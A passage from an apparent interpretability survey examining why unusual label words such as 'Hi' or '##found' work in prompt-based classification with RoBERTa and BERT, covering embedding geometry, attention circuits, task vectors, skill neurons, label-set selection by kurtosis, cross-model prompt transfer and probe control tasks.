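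The score formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that the model raises the score of "owl" by moving its final vector from $\mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{h} + t\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{owl}}$, with $t$ above zero. The score of any other token $v$ changes by

$$t\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{owl}} \cdot \mathbf{w}_v)$$

When the logit of "owl" rises, so does the logit of every token whose output embedding has a positive dot product with that of "owl". If "087" is one of these tokens, it could serve as a label word for texts about owls.

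Having fewer dimensions than words forces only a little entanglement between the words' vectors. Among 50,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.03 or more, positive or negative. Any stronger link must come from where training placed the vectors.

Later work supports the geometric claim more than the claim about owls. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to give one chosen token a higher probability and measuring how the other tokens' scores changed. Scores tended to rise more for tokens whose output embeddings were closer to that of the chosen token, with a rank correlation of 0.44. A shift of the final vector in a single direction accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation in these rises.

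*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* argues that the effect doesn't need entanglement across the vocabulary, and traces it to a few places in the training text where models with different preferences would have written different tokens. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training only the input embeddings strengthened the effect, while training only the output embeddings did not strengthen it to a comparable degree. This also suggests that the geometry of the output embeddings is not the main cause.

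*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) argues that similar embeddings, shared behaviour and causal influence each need separate evidence. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the expected pattern disappeared when the comparison included only numbers with the same token count.

These disputes are about how a preference for owls passes between models. Explaining why odd label words work requires only the narrower fact that unrelated tokens' scores can rise together. But the evidence for that fact comes from models that predict the next word, so it doesn't show how strongly RoBERTa's tokens are entangled.

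### Why the vectors are where they are

The main objection to the geometric view is that its derivation applies to every pair of label words, including "great / terrible". Saying that "Hi" works because its embedding lies in a useful direction only restates the puzzle unless one can also explain how the embedding got there.

Training on hidden words gives part of the answer. With ordinary gradient descent, one prediction changes the output embedding of word $v$ by

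$$\eta\,\bigl(y_v - p(v)\bigr)\,\mathbf{h}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gave the word, and $y_v$ is 1 if it was the hidden word and 0 otherwise. The embedding moves towards the mask vector when the word is correct and away from it when the word is wrong. Over many predictions, it becomes a record of the places where writers used the word.

The geometric view is compatible with the view that odd label words make sense in their place in the sentence. If writers put "Except" before sentences that conflict with what came before, training will pull the word's embedding towards the vectors the model computes for a mask in that position. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that RoBERTa uses the same embeddings to represent words in its input, so that use also shapes them.

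Rare fragments such as "##found" are seldom the right answer during training, so their positions may depend more on their random starting values. Training the same model twice from different random starts would test this. "Except" should line up with contradiction in both models. If "##found" lined up with entailment in only one, its role there would be due to chance in that training run.

Fine-tuning weakens the link between these positions and the final classifier because it moves the mask vectors. Even if "cat" minus "dog" starts at right angles to the class difference, training can push the mask vectors of favourable reviews in the "cat" minus "dog" direction.

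### Measuring the preference for "cat"

To test directly whether RoBERTa treats "cat" as more positive than "dog", one can score both words on the test reviews before any fine-tuning and subtract the score of "dog" from that of "cat". The result can be summarised as the probability that this difference is larger for a random favourable review than for a random unfavourable one. The probability is 50 per cent if the difference is unrelated to sentiment, and it doesn't depend on the words' biases or on any cut-off.

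SST-2 has 872 test reviews, so a figure below 46 or above 54 per cent would be unlikely to result from the choice of reviews. But one of any two words must come out ahead, so the result would mean little alone. To see whether "cat" and "dog" stand out, one would need the same figure for several hundred other pairs of animal names, and for reviews of other things.

Cho and colleagues published a similar measurement. They ran 2,048 prompts about restaurant reviews through OPT-2.7B and plotted the final vectors along the difference between the output embeddings of "positive" and "negative". The two classes overlapped heavily even with these obvious words. They used a different model and prompts that contained labelled examples, so the case of "cat" and "dog" remains open.

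If RoBERTa's figure for the animals were 60 per cent or more, the model would have a real preference, and the next step would be to look for the reason in its training text.

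## What has been measured inside the model

Scoring "cat" and "dog" on film reviews would show whether RoBERTa's preference between the two words changes with the review's sentiment, but not which parts of the model produce that change. To find those parts, researchers have to examine the layers that lead to the final scores. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately with thousands of units called neurons.

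Some studies record what these components do and compare it with the model's answers. Others change a component and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can see from a recording that a neuron is more active after favourable reviews, but they have to change the neuron to show that the classifier depends on it.

### Reading a layer through the output embeddings

The simplest recording method, the logit lens, treats the vector at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. *FlexModel* (2023) gives the formula. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $N$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, the score of word $v$ at that layer is

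$$s_\ell(v) = \mathbf{w}_v \cdot N(\mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

plus any bias. With this method one could look for the layer at which "Hi" starts to score higher after entailing pairs than after contradicting ones.

Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, used the lens to compare label words in Flan-T5-xl, a Google model with three billion parameters. The model sorted social media posts by their stance towards a rumour. It did better with a label set containing "neutral" than with one containing "comment", and "neutral" also rose towards the top of the vocabulary at an earlier layer. The researchers had expected poor label words to emerge only in the last layers, and reported that this happened in some cases.

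The comparison is weak because the lens favours some words over others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found such biases in GPT-Neo-2.7B at every layer until the very end, so "neutral" might rise early for reasons unrelated to the task. Comparing the same word's scores on different inputs is safer. If the lens adds three points to "Yes" at layer 12 whatever the input, subtracting the average score for "Yes" on contradicting pairs from its average on entailing pairs removes the error.

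Subtraction doesn't help if the model stores the class in a form that the output embeddings don't match. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens often returns gibberish in early layers for this reason. The information may therefore be present even when the lens shows no difference. The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a separate translation for each layer, trained to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that the choice of lens made little difference with the labels POS and NEG, though this was an exploratory check on 100 prompts.

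Both lenses suit models that normalise vectors before each processing step. RoBERTa normalises them afterwards and passes the last layer's vector through a small extra network before scoring words, so readings from its middle layers would need more caution.

### Label words as places to store the examples

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model stores information at the label words in a prompt's examples. In early layers, information from each example moves to the label word that follows it. In later layers, the model uses that information at the final position, where it gives its answer.

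They estimated how much each attention link mattered by multiplying its strength by how quickly the model's error changed with that strength. In GPT2-XL, the links from example texts to label words mattered most in early layers, and those from label words to the final position mattered most in later ones. The strength of attention from the final position to each label word in the later layers also predicted the model's answer fairly well, with an AUC near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

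Besides making these recordings, Wang and colleagues intervened by stopping the label words from attending to any earlier word, in five layers at a time. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the output substantially in both GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Blocking it in the last five layers had almost no effect, and the same was true of blocking randomly chosen non-label words.

One published case suggests that the blocking damaged the model's ability to produce the right kind of word, but not its ability to choose among the labels. After the first five layers were blocked, the model still gave "World" a higher probability than the other three labels for a news article about world affairs. But its five most probable words changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A".

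In another intervention, Wang and colleagues removed the examples and gave the model only the saved internal vectors of some words from those examples. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy on four tasks. Every version except the first also kept the formatting, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full examples | 56.8% |
| Saved vectors of the label words | 55.6% |
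| Saved vectors of other words, best of 20 random sets | 52.3% |
| The label words as plain text | 40.8% |
| Saved vectors of other words, one random set | 31.5% |

The label words' vectors contain almost everything the model needs from the examples, and far more than the words do as plain text. But one of the 20 random sets of vectors scored within about three points of them, so the model also keeps useful information elsewhere.

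The pattern also holds for arbitrary labels. GPT2-XL and GPT-J did little better than guessing when "A" and "B" stood for the two kinds of film review, so Wang and colleagues used LLaMA-33B, which reached 83 per cent with eight examples per class. Blocking the label words in the model's early layers again impaired it the most.

#### Later challenges

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* examines what the model uses from the labels by giving each attention head two scores. The recognition score measures how much of the head's output lies in the space spanned by the label words' output embeddings, which makes the labels as a group more likely. The learning score measures how much the output favours the correct label over the others.

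Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, so in these prompts they attend to the labels. In Llama3-8B, the top tenth of induction heads ranked, on average, within about the top 20 per cent for recognition but only at about the 50 per cent mark for learning, as randomly chosen heads would. Much of the information passed on from label words may therefore indicate which answers are available, as with the news article.

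Wang and colleagues found that GPT2-XL tended to confuse classes whose label words had similar "key" vectors, which help determine how much attention each token receives. Li and colleagues tested whether this similarity predicted which label sets would work badly when the prompt listed the options but gave no examples. They found no significant correlation on four datasets with either of two models.

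### A circuit for arbitrary labels

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the process in more detail in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three to four billion parameters each. Their main method, activation patching, uses two prompts that match token for token except in one place. They run the model on both, copy one component's output from the second run into the first, and measure how much the margin changes. The margin is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. An increase of one unit, or nat, multiplies the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other's by about 2.7.

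In one experiment, researchers swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the correct answer. An attention head uses keys to select positions, then copies "value" vectors from them. In Qwen3-4B, transferring only the label words' value vectors between the two versions of the prompt, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, reproduced 86 per cent of the swap's effect.

They then kept the labels the same and replaced one example's sentence with one of the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Copying over only the keys at the label words in the same layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats. The position of each label word thus holds both which word it is and which class of sentence came before it. To label a new sentence, the model finds positions with a matching class and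 copies their labels.

Results from Llama-3.2-3B support the storage idea but differ on the timing. The label words' vectors in the first seven layers carried almost none of the effect of changing a sentence's class, and those in layers 7 to 20 carried most of it. *Label Words are Anchors* blocked information from reaching the label words in the first five layers. This also hides the formatting from them, so the damage need not come from losing the class. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the models.

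No single head was essential, since disabling any one lowered Qwen's margin by at most 0.14 nats. Disabling 20 of the heads that read the labels lowered it by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Another 24 heads worked against the most recent label, and disabling them raised the margin by 1.39 nats.

#### Where a word's own meaning comes in

Gao and Gao also used labels with meanings, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences on those topics, and then exchanged the two words. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the words' meanings, then

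$$\text{ordinary labels} = R + P, \qquad \text{exchanged labels} = R - P$$

In Qwen, the margin was about 5.4 nats with ordinary labels, and $R$ was 2.86. This implies that $P$ was about 2.5 and that the margin with exchanged labels was only about 0.3. The effects of the examples and the label meanings nearly cancel out when the labels are exchanged, which fits the finding that mid-sized models follow reversed labels only part of the time.

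Gao and Gao concluded that the meaning part lies outside the circuit. Part of their evidence is that removing most of the feed-forward networks reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels and by 1.1 with arbitrary ones. But meaningful labels start with a margin about three times as large, so the proportional losses are similar.

Even when a model learns both arbitrary and meaningful labels from examples, it doesn't use quite the same components for each. When the researchers kept only the heads they had identified using arbitrary labels, Qwen lost 2.16 of the 2.86 nats in $R$ on meaningful labels. They had to add 110 heads to recover the loss.

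### Task vectors and function vectors

Another line of work asks whether the model condenses all its examples into one vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argued that it often does, and that this "task vector" then steers how the model handles a new input. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes one way to extract such a vector:

1. Write 100 prompts, each with 60 examples of the same task and a new question.
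2. At a chosen layer, average the model's vectors at the last token, where the answer should come next.
3. Give the model a question with no examples, and put the average in place of its own vector at that position and layer.
4. Repeat this for every layer and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) builds a similar vector from attention heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes how the method records each head's average output on normal prompts and inserts it into prompts with shuffled answers. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that do most to restore the correct answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the two kinds of vector carry similar information, mostly at the colon just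 before each answer. Its attempts to use function vectors in Gemma 3 models failed.

Researchers disagree about whether a task vector represents the task or the label words. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes task vectors as abstract information, such as "find the antonym", that doesn't depend on particular examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* gives a simpler explanation for part of their success. Without examples, the model's final vector lies far from the space of the label words, and outputs from the recognition heads move it there.

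The scoring formula limits what a single vector could do. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the difference between two label words' output embeddings and $\mathbf{t}$ the added vector. If one adds $\mathbf{t}$ at the very end, apart from any rescaling, the gap between the words' scores becomes

$$\mathbf{d} \cdot (\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{t}) + c = (\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{h} + c) + \mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{t}$$

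The extra term is the same for every text. It can correct a constant preference for one label, but it can't make "foo" score higher after favourable reviews and "bar" after unfavourable ones unless the frozen model already separates the two kinds of review. Learning a new mapping requires adding the vector at an earlier layer, so that later layers can combine it with the text.

A good test would be to make one vector from reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" and another from the same reviews labelled "foo" and "bar", then insert each into prompts with no examples. If the vectors carry only the task, both should produce the same answers. The circuit that Gao and Gao found is a reason to expect different answers, because it looks up arbitrary labels at their positions in the prompt, and a prompt without examples contains no labels to look up.

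### Skill neurons in RoBERTa

The studies described so far all used models that generate text. The nearest evidence on a masked language model comes from *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers, and kept its weights frozen. For each task, they used prompt tuning, which meant training a few vectors to place before the input so that the right label word would score highest in the blank.

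They then tested every feed-forward neuron as a classifier. A neuron's baseline is its average activation over the training texts, measured at one of the added vectors. The neuron counts as predicting one class if its activation on a new text is above the baseline, and the other class if it isn't. They scored each neuron by its accuracy, reversing its predictions if it was usually wrong, and averaged the scores over five training runs. They called the most accurate neurons skill neurons.

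For MNLI's three classes, they combined a neuron that separated entailment from contradiction with one that picked out the neutral class. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Guessing | Top neurons, untrained model | Top neurons, hand-written prompt | Top neurons, tuned prompt | Whole model, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
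| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 40.5 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

On film reviews (SST-2), a single neuron does about as well as the whole model. A model with random weights does poorly, so picking the best of many neurons doesn't explain this result. Wang and colleagues concluded that the neurons acquire their skills in pre-training, and the results with hand-written prompts support this for SST-2. On MNLI, where searches return odder label words, the top neurons are only seven points above guessing until the prompt is tuned.

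In the most relevant test for odd label words, Wang and colleagues replaced the sensible words with random ones. They tuned prompts for five random choices and ranked the neurons by accuracy each time. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.87. So largely the same neurons distinguish the classes whatever the label words are, and the tuned prompt connects them to the words it was trained to produce. This fits the view that a model can be trained to use almost any label word. It is weaker evidence about why an untrained model would favour "Hi", because all the prompts had been tuned.

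To check that the model depends on these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the neurons' activations. Accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed neurons in random order. The neurons also mattered in models trained by two other methods that leave the neurons' weights unchanged. This shows that the neurons contribute to the answer, but not how they lead to a particular label word.

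They also argued that skill neurons do not simply detect sentiment words, but their own example is mixed evidence, because the words whose embeddings pointed most strongly away from the top SST-2 neuron included "sham", "bogus" and "unnatural". In a follow-up, *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) again found skill neurons in RoBERTa. But on test data designed to mislead the model, these neurons were no longer among the most predictive, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell below chance. These neurons seem to track features that usually go with a class rather than the class itself.

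### Better label words and outlier neurons

Li and colleagues looked inside the model for a sign of which label words would work. They used nine datasets for stance classification, which means deciding whether a text supports or opposes a claim. The prompt listed the labels as options and the model wrote its choice, whereas in fill-in-the-blank setups the prompt never mentions the label words. They collected synonyms from a dictionary database and from the chatbot Claude, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and compared 31 to 248 label sets per dataset.

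Changing only the labels moved scores by more than ten points on every dataset. These are some of the widest ranges, as macro-F1 scores out of 100:

| Dataset | Model | Worst labels | Dataset's own labels | Best labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perspectrum (debates) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 37.6 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| ibmcs (debates and Wikipedia) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.0 | 75.9 | 89.8 |
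| semeval (social media) | Flan-T5-xl, 3 billion | 16.6 | 46.7 | 70.6 |

Every option was a sensible word. On semeval, Flan-T5 did best with "accept", "reject" and "neutral", but with "support", "deny" and "neither" it tended to answer "support" every time. Reordering the options or using longer labels, such as "agree with the claim", usually mattered much less, though each had large effects in a few cases.

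#### Kurtosis

Li and colleagues suspected that poor label words made a few neurons unusually active. They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie very far from the average. For activations $a$ with mean $\mu$,

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (a-\mu)^4}{\bigl(\text{average of } (a-\mu)^2\bigr)^2}$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. These invented sets of ten neurons all have an average activation of 1:

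| Activations | Average of $(a-\mu)^2$ | Average of $(a-\mu)^4$ | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| five at 0, five at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| eight at 0, two at 5 | 4 | 52 | 3.25 |
| nine at 0, one at 10 | 9 | 657 | 8.1 |

One extreme neuron gives a higher kurtosis here than two moderate ones, so a low score does not necessarily mean fewer outlier neurons, although Li and colleagues describe the measure as reflecting their number.

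The researchers measured the kurtosis of the last layer's neuron activations as the model produced the first token of its answer, then averaged it over all the texts for each label set. Across three models and 11 datasets (nine on stance and two on topics), 28 of the 33 rank correlations between kurtosis and performance were negative, and the lowest was −0.60. The paper marks 21 of the 33 as significant, but the marks probably contain errors, because two correlations of about −0.58 are unmarked and one of −0.17 is marked, although all three were calculated from 62 label sets.

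#### Choosing labels by kurtosis

The resulting method, LOADS, picks the label set with the lowest average kurtosis on 100 unlabelled texts. The table shows the published test scores averaged over the 11 datasets.

| Model | Dataset's own labels | LOADS | Datasets where LOADS did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 52.6 | 60.9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.1 | 62.9 | 10 |
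| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 67.3 | 67.8 | 6 |
| Flan-T5-xl, 3 billion | 65.8 | 66.1 | 7 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, 13 billion | 66.3 | 66.4 | 7 |

LOADS helps the two Llama models considerably and makes almost no difference, on average, to the others. The largest gain was with Llama 3 on emergent, a news dataset, where the score rose from 34 to 59. On AG News, both Flan-T5 models did much better with the original labels, probably because they had been trained on that dataset.

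Even where kurtosis predicts performance well, it may not cause that performance. Li and colleagues measured kurtosis while the model was producing a label, so different label words would give different activations even if the model represented the task equally well. A word that often appeared as an answer in Llama 3's training data might produce both low kurtosis and good accuracy, without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, researchers would have to reduce the extreme activations without changing the label words and see whether accuracy improved. Li and colleagues did not run this test. They also compared only sensible synonyms, so their results don't show whether kurtosis could identify a useful odd word.

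### Swapping activations between matched sentence pairs

None of these studies compares an odd label word with a sensible one in a masked language model. Activation patching could do this for "Hi" and "Yes" in RoBERTa-large. The inputs would be pairs that differ in a single token, such as these:

- "A man is playing a guitar on stage? ____, the man is making music."
- "A man is playing a guitar on stage? ____, the man is making lunch."

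The first is an entailment and the second is not. Researchers would run the model on both and copy one component's output at the blank from the first run into the second. They would then measure how much the scores of "Yes" and "Hi" rise, subtracting the average change for a large set of other words because some components may raise every score. After repeating this for every component, they could check whether the ones that raise "Yes" also raise "Hi".

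They should record the scores of "Watch" and "Worse" as well, in case those two words do most of the work.

The experiment needs several controls. Replacing "music" with "noise" preserves the entailment, so the swap should have little effect. Testing "Hello" and a few hundred random words from the search's shortlist would show how much overlap with "Yes" is normal. Researchers should also choose the important components using one set of pairs and confirm them on another. Copying the entire mask vector would by definition reproduce the full change in every word's score, so only copying smaller parts is informative.

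The experiment needs at least four versions of the model: the frozen one, one fine-tuned with "Yes / Maybe / No", one with "Hi / Watch / Worse" and one with random words, all on the same examples. The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Frozen model | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples pick the words | On new pairs, "Hi" responds to entailment no more than other shortlisted words do. | Words chosen from a different sample work about as well. |
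| The words make sense in their place | "Hi" and "Hello" respond through the same components, and less so if the blank moves. | "Hi" needs smaller changes to the model than a random word does. |
| Fine-tuning can teach almost any word | "Hi" may not respond at all. | Mostly the same components carry the class for "Yes", "Hi" and random words. |
| A label word is only a direction | Words with similarly placed embeddings respond alike, whatever they mean. | Training moves the mask vectors along the differences between the label words' embeddings. |

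More than one row could be right. "Hi" might have a weak link with entailment in the frozen model because of how people use it, be selected in the search by luck, and get most of its final accuracy from fine-tuning.

Each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers has 16 attention heads. Testing every head and every feed-forward network on 500 sentence pairs would take about 204,000 runs per version of the model, which a single graphics card could manage. The first step, which takes even less compute, is to score "Hi" in the frozen model on a few thousand new pairs. If its score doesn't depend on entailment, there is nothing to trace in that model, and only the fine-tuned versions need the full experiment.

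## Whether the words explain what the model has understood

Perhaps "Hi" is RoBERTa's word for entailment. On this view, predicting hidden words gave the model its own concept of one sentence following from another, and the search found the word that matches this concept. The word looks odd only because people use it differently. If this view is right, anyone could learn how a model understands a task by reading its label words.

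This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the model can tell entailing pairs from other pairs, and a frozen model that classifies new texts correctly is good evidence for that. The second is that the word means entailment to the model, which correct classification doesn't show. A clerk who puts red stickers on urgent letters can recognise urgent letters, but red doesn't mean "urgent" to the clerk elsewhere, and blue stickers would have worked as well.

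### Prompting as a lower bound

Shin and colleagues argued that prompts are better evidence about a model than probes. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a distinction that was not in the model. A prompt adds almost no trained parts. If a frozen model classifies 69 per cent of sentence pairs correctly by filling in a blank, its existing knowledge must be enough for at least that accuracy, and a better prompt might reveal more. They therefore said that prompting gives a lower bound on a model's knowledge.

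But the search does learn something from labelled data, because it uses the data to choose the tokens. Suppose a prompt has five trigger tokens and three label words for each of three classes, all from a vocabulary of 50,000. The choice of these 14 tokens can hold up to

$$14 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 220 \text{ bits}$$

of information. That is far less than a probe's thousands of adjustable numbers can hold, but it is enough for a rule of thumb such as "answer 'contradiction' if the second sentence contains 'no'".

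Even a sound lower bound would apply to the whole prompt, not to the meaning of any word in it. BERT identified entailment better than chance with "Agency" among its label words, but it doesn't follow that "Agency" means entailment to BERT.

### Words that steer models but puzzle people

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that odd words can mean something to a model. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google chat model with four billion parameters, and trained only that word's embedding. Each training prompt asked a question and requested "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and the target answer was a single sentence. After training, Gemma gave single-sentence answers when a prompt contained the new word.

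The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they requested "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they have similar effects on models.

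They tested synonyms for seven kinds of answer by putting each one in the prompt in place of the trained word. If $x$ is the measurement with the synonym, such as the number of sentences, the score is

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

where $x_{\text{base}}$ is the measurement with no added request and $x_{\text{training}}$ is the average for the training answers, which was 1.2 sentences in this case. "Lack" therefore closes (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65 per cent, of the gap. The table shows some of the other results. The starting word is the one whose embedding the new word had before training.

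| Kind of answer | Starting word | Gemma's synonyms and the share of the gap that each closed |
|---|---|---|
| one sentence | accurate | statement 86%, text 60%, declaration 51%, record 0% |
| short | accurate | identical 57%, precise 48%, exact 36%, accurate 27% |
| flattering | single | unrivaled 25%, unmatched 17%, unique 17%, uncommon 10% |
| wrong | single | tiny 24%, small 14%, little 14%, mini 14% |
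| full of the word "like" | single | single 5%, solitary 2%, lone 1%, isolated 1% |

Many of these are synonyms of the starting word, such as "exact" and "precise" for "accurate", and "solitary" and "lone" for "single". Training may have changed the new word's effect on answers while leaving enough of its old embedding for Gemma to list the old word's synonyms. Some results also have an ordinary explanation, since asking for a precise answer is a reasonable way to get a short one.

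The scores compare each synonym with no request, rather than with a random adjective. "Accurate" alone closes 27 per cent of the gap for short answers, so part of the effect may come from adding almost any adjective. The score of zero for "record" shows that not every word works. "Lack" is the most striking case, but Hewitt and colleagues describe the experiment behind it as informal.

The synonyms are also used differently from label words. "Lack" is part of the input and changes what the model writes, whereas "Hi" is a possible output whose score represents a class. A closer test would ask a generative model to "Write a Hi sentence to follow this one" and check whether it writes entailing sentences more often than with "Hello" or "Watch".

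### Whether odd prompts work in other models

If odd words had the same meaning across models, a prompt found with one model should work in others. A prompt that works in only one model could still reflect a concept unique to that model, but this would be hard to distinguish from a quirk of the model's weights.

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran AutoPrompt on 15 models in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* For each of 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, the search produced five tokens to place before the blank. The answers were names, so these prompts had no label words. The researchers then tried each model's prompts on the other models. The table gives the percentage of facts that a model completed correctly. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 26.9%.

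| Model tested | Hand-written prompts | Prompts found with the same model | Prompts found with BERT-base | Prompts found with T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 20.8 |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 26.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 17.0 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 13.1 |
| T5-large | 28.2 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 42.0 |

The prompts produced by BERT-base lose accuracy on most other models but still beat the hand-written prompts on all five models. Those produced by T5-large do worse than the hand-written prompts on every model except T5-large. Some odd prompts therefore work across models, while others suit mainly the model that produced them.

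The part of a prompt that transfers between models may be ordinary English. Rakotonirina and colleagues used separate word vectors to measure how close each automatic prompt was in meaning to the hand-written prompt for the same kind of fact. Across their sets of prompts, closeness correlated above 0.9 with accuracy on the model used in the search. But closeness didn't explain transfer, because the prompts that transferred best were less close to the hand-written prompts than BERT-base's own were. Those prompts came from a search in which BERT-base proposed tokens and T5-large chose among them. Word order also mattered, since shuffling the tokens in BERT-base's prompts cut its accuracy from 50.1 to 11.5 per cent.

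Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, found much stronger transfer with longer strings. They took a sentence, shuffled its words and inserted symbols, then replaced tokens one at a time to make it easier for two seven-billion-parameter models to recover the original. They gave the resulting jumbles of words, code and punctuation to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about the content in plain English. One set of questions was about invented companies and people, and the other was simple mathematics problems.

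| Version of the text | Questions about invented facts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with inserted symbols | 54% | 27% |
| After the search | 80% | 54% |

The search improves on the shuffled text by 26 or 27 points, so it finds something that models outside the search can use. Duan and colleagues concluded that these strings share features across models and are not glitches of particular models.

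However, the strings still contain many of the original words. A problem about starfish and a seastar became a string containing "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and "14". When Duan and colleagues barred the original words from the search, the results were much worse. So their evidence shows that different models can recover garbled English, but it gives little support to the idea that unrelated words have a hidden meaning.

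In another comparison, they kept only the most influential words of each original problem. Even with 70 per cent of the tokens left, accuracy was between 12 and 25 per cent, compared with 41 to 75 per cent for the searched strings. But the low scores may show only that the shortened problems lacked necessary information, since the published example is missing the number 14 and can't be solved without it.

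### How much the search itself can learn

A method that finds a pattern in a model's vectors may have learned the pattern from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe should be able to learn them only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is

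$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) applies this check to a method that uses prompting as a probe. The method reached 74.48 per cent on the random tags and 19.80 points more on the real ones, so its selectivity is

$$94.28 - 74.48 = 19.80$$

A prompt-based method can learn arbitrary tags this well, so a result obtained with prompts doesn't necessarily reflect the model's own distinctions. However, the figure doesn't apply directly to label words found by AutoPrompt, which is a different method.

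The figure can also be interpreted another way. The paper's other tests suggest that prompting is the most selective of the methods compared, and the paper questions whether the probe alone accounts for success on a control task. The model's vectors record which word is present, and that is enough to look up a random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a related objection. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve a control task is therefore purely to memorise each word's tag, which makes it unlike the task it is meant to match.

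Researchers still use control tasks, some of which rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts which of a model's internal states will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from earlier in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

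A similar control for label words would sort sentence pairs by a meaningless rule. For example, researchers could randomly assign each possible first word of the second sentence to one of three classes, then search for label words as usual. If the resulting words worked about as well on new pairs as "##found" and its partners do on entailment, the success of "##found" would be poor evidence that BERT has a concept of entailment.

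#### Models that have learned nothing

Another control is to run the same method on a model with random weights. Such a model still turns different inputs into different vectors, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that probes can extract a good deal of information from them. Results from a trained model should therefore count only to the extent that they beat this baseline.

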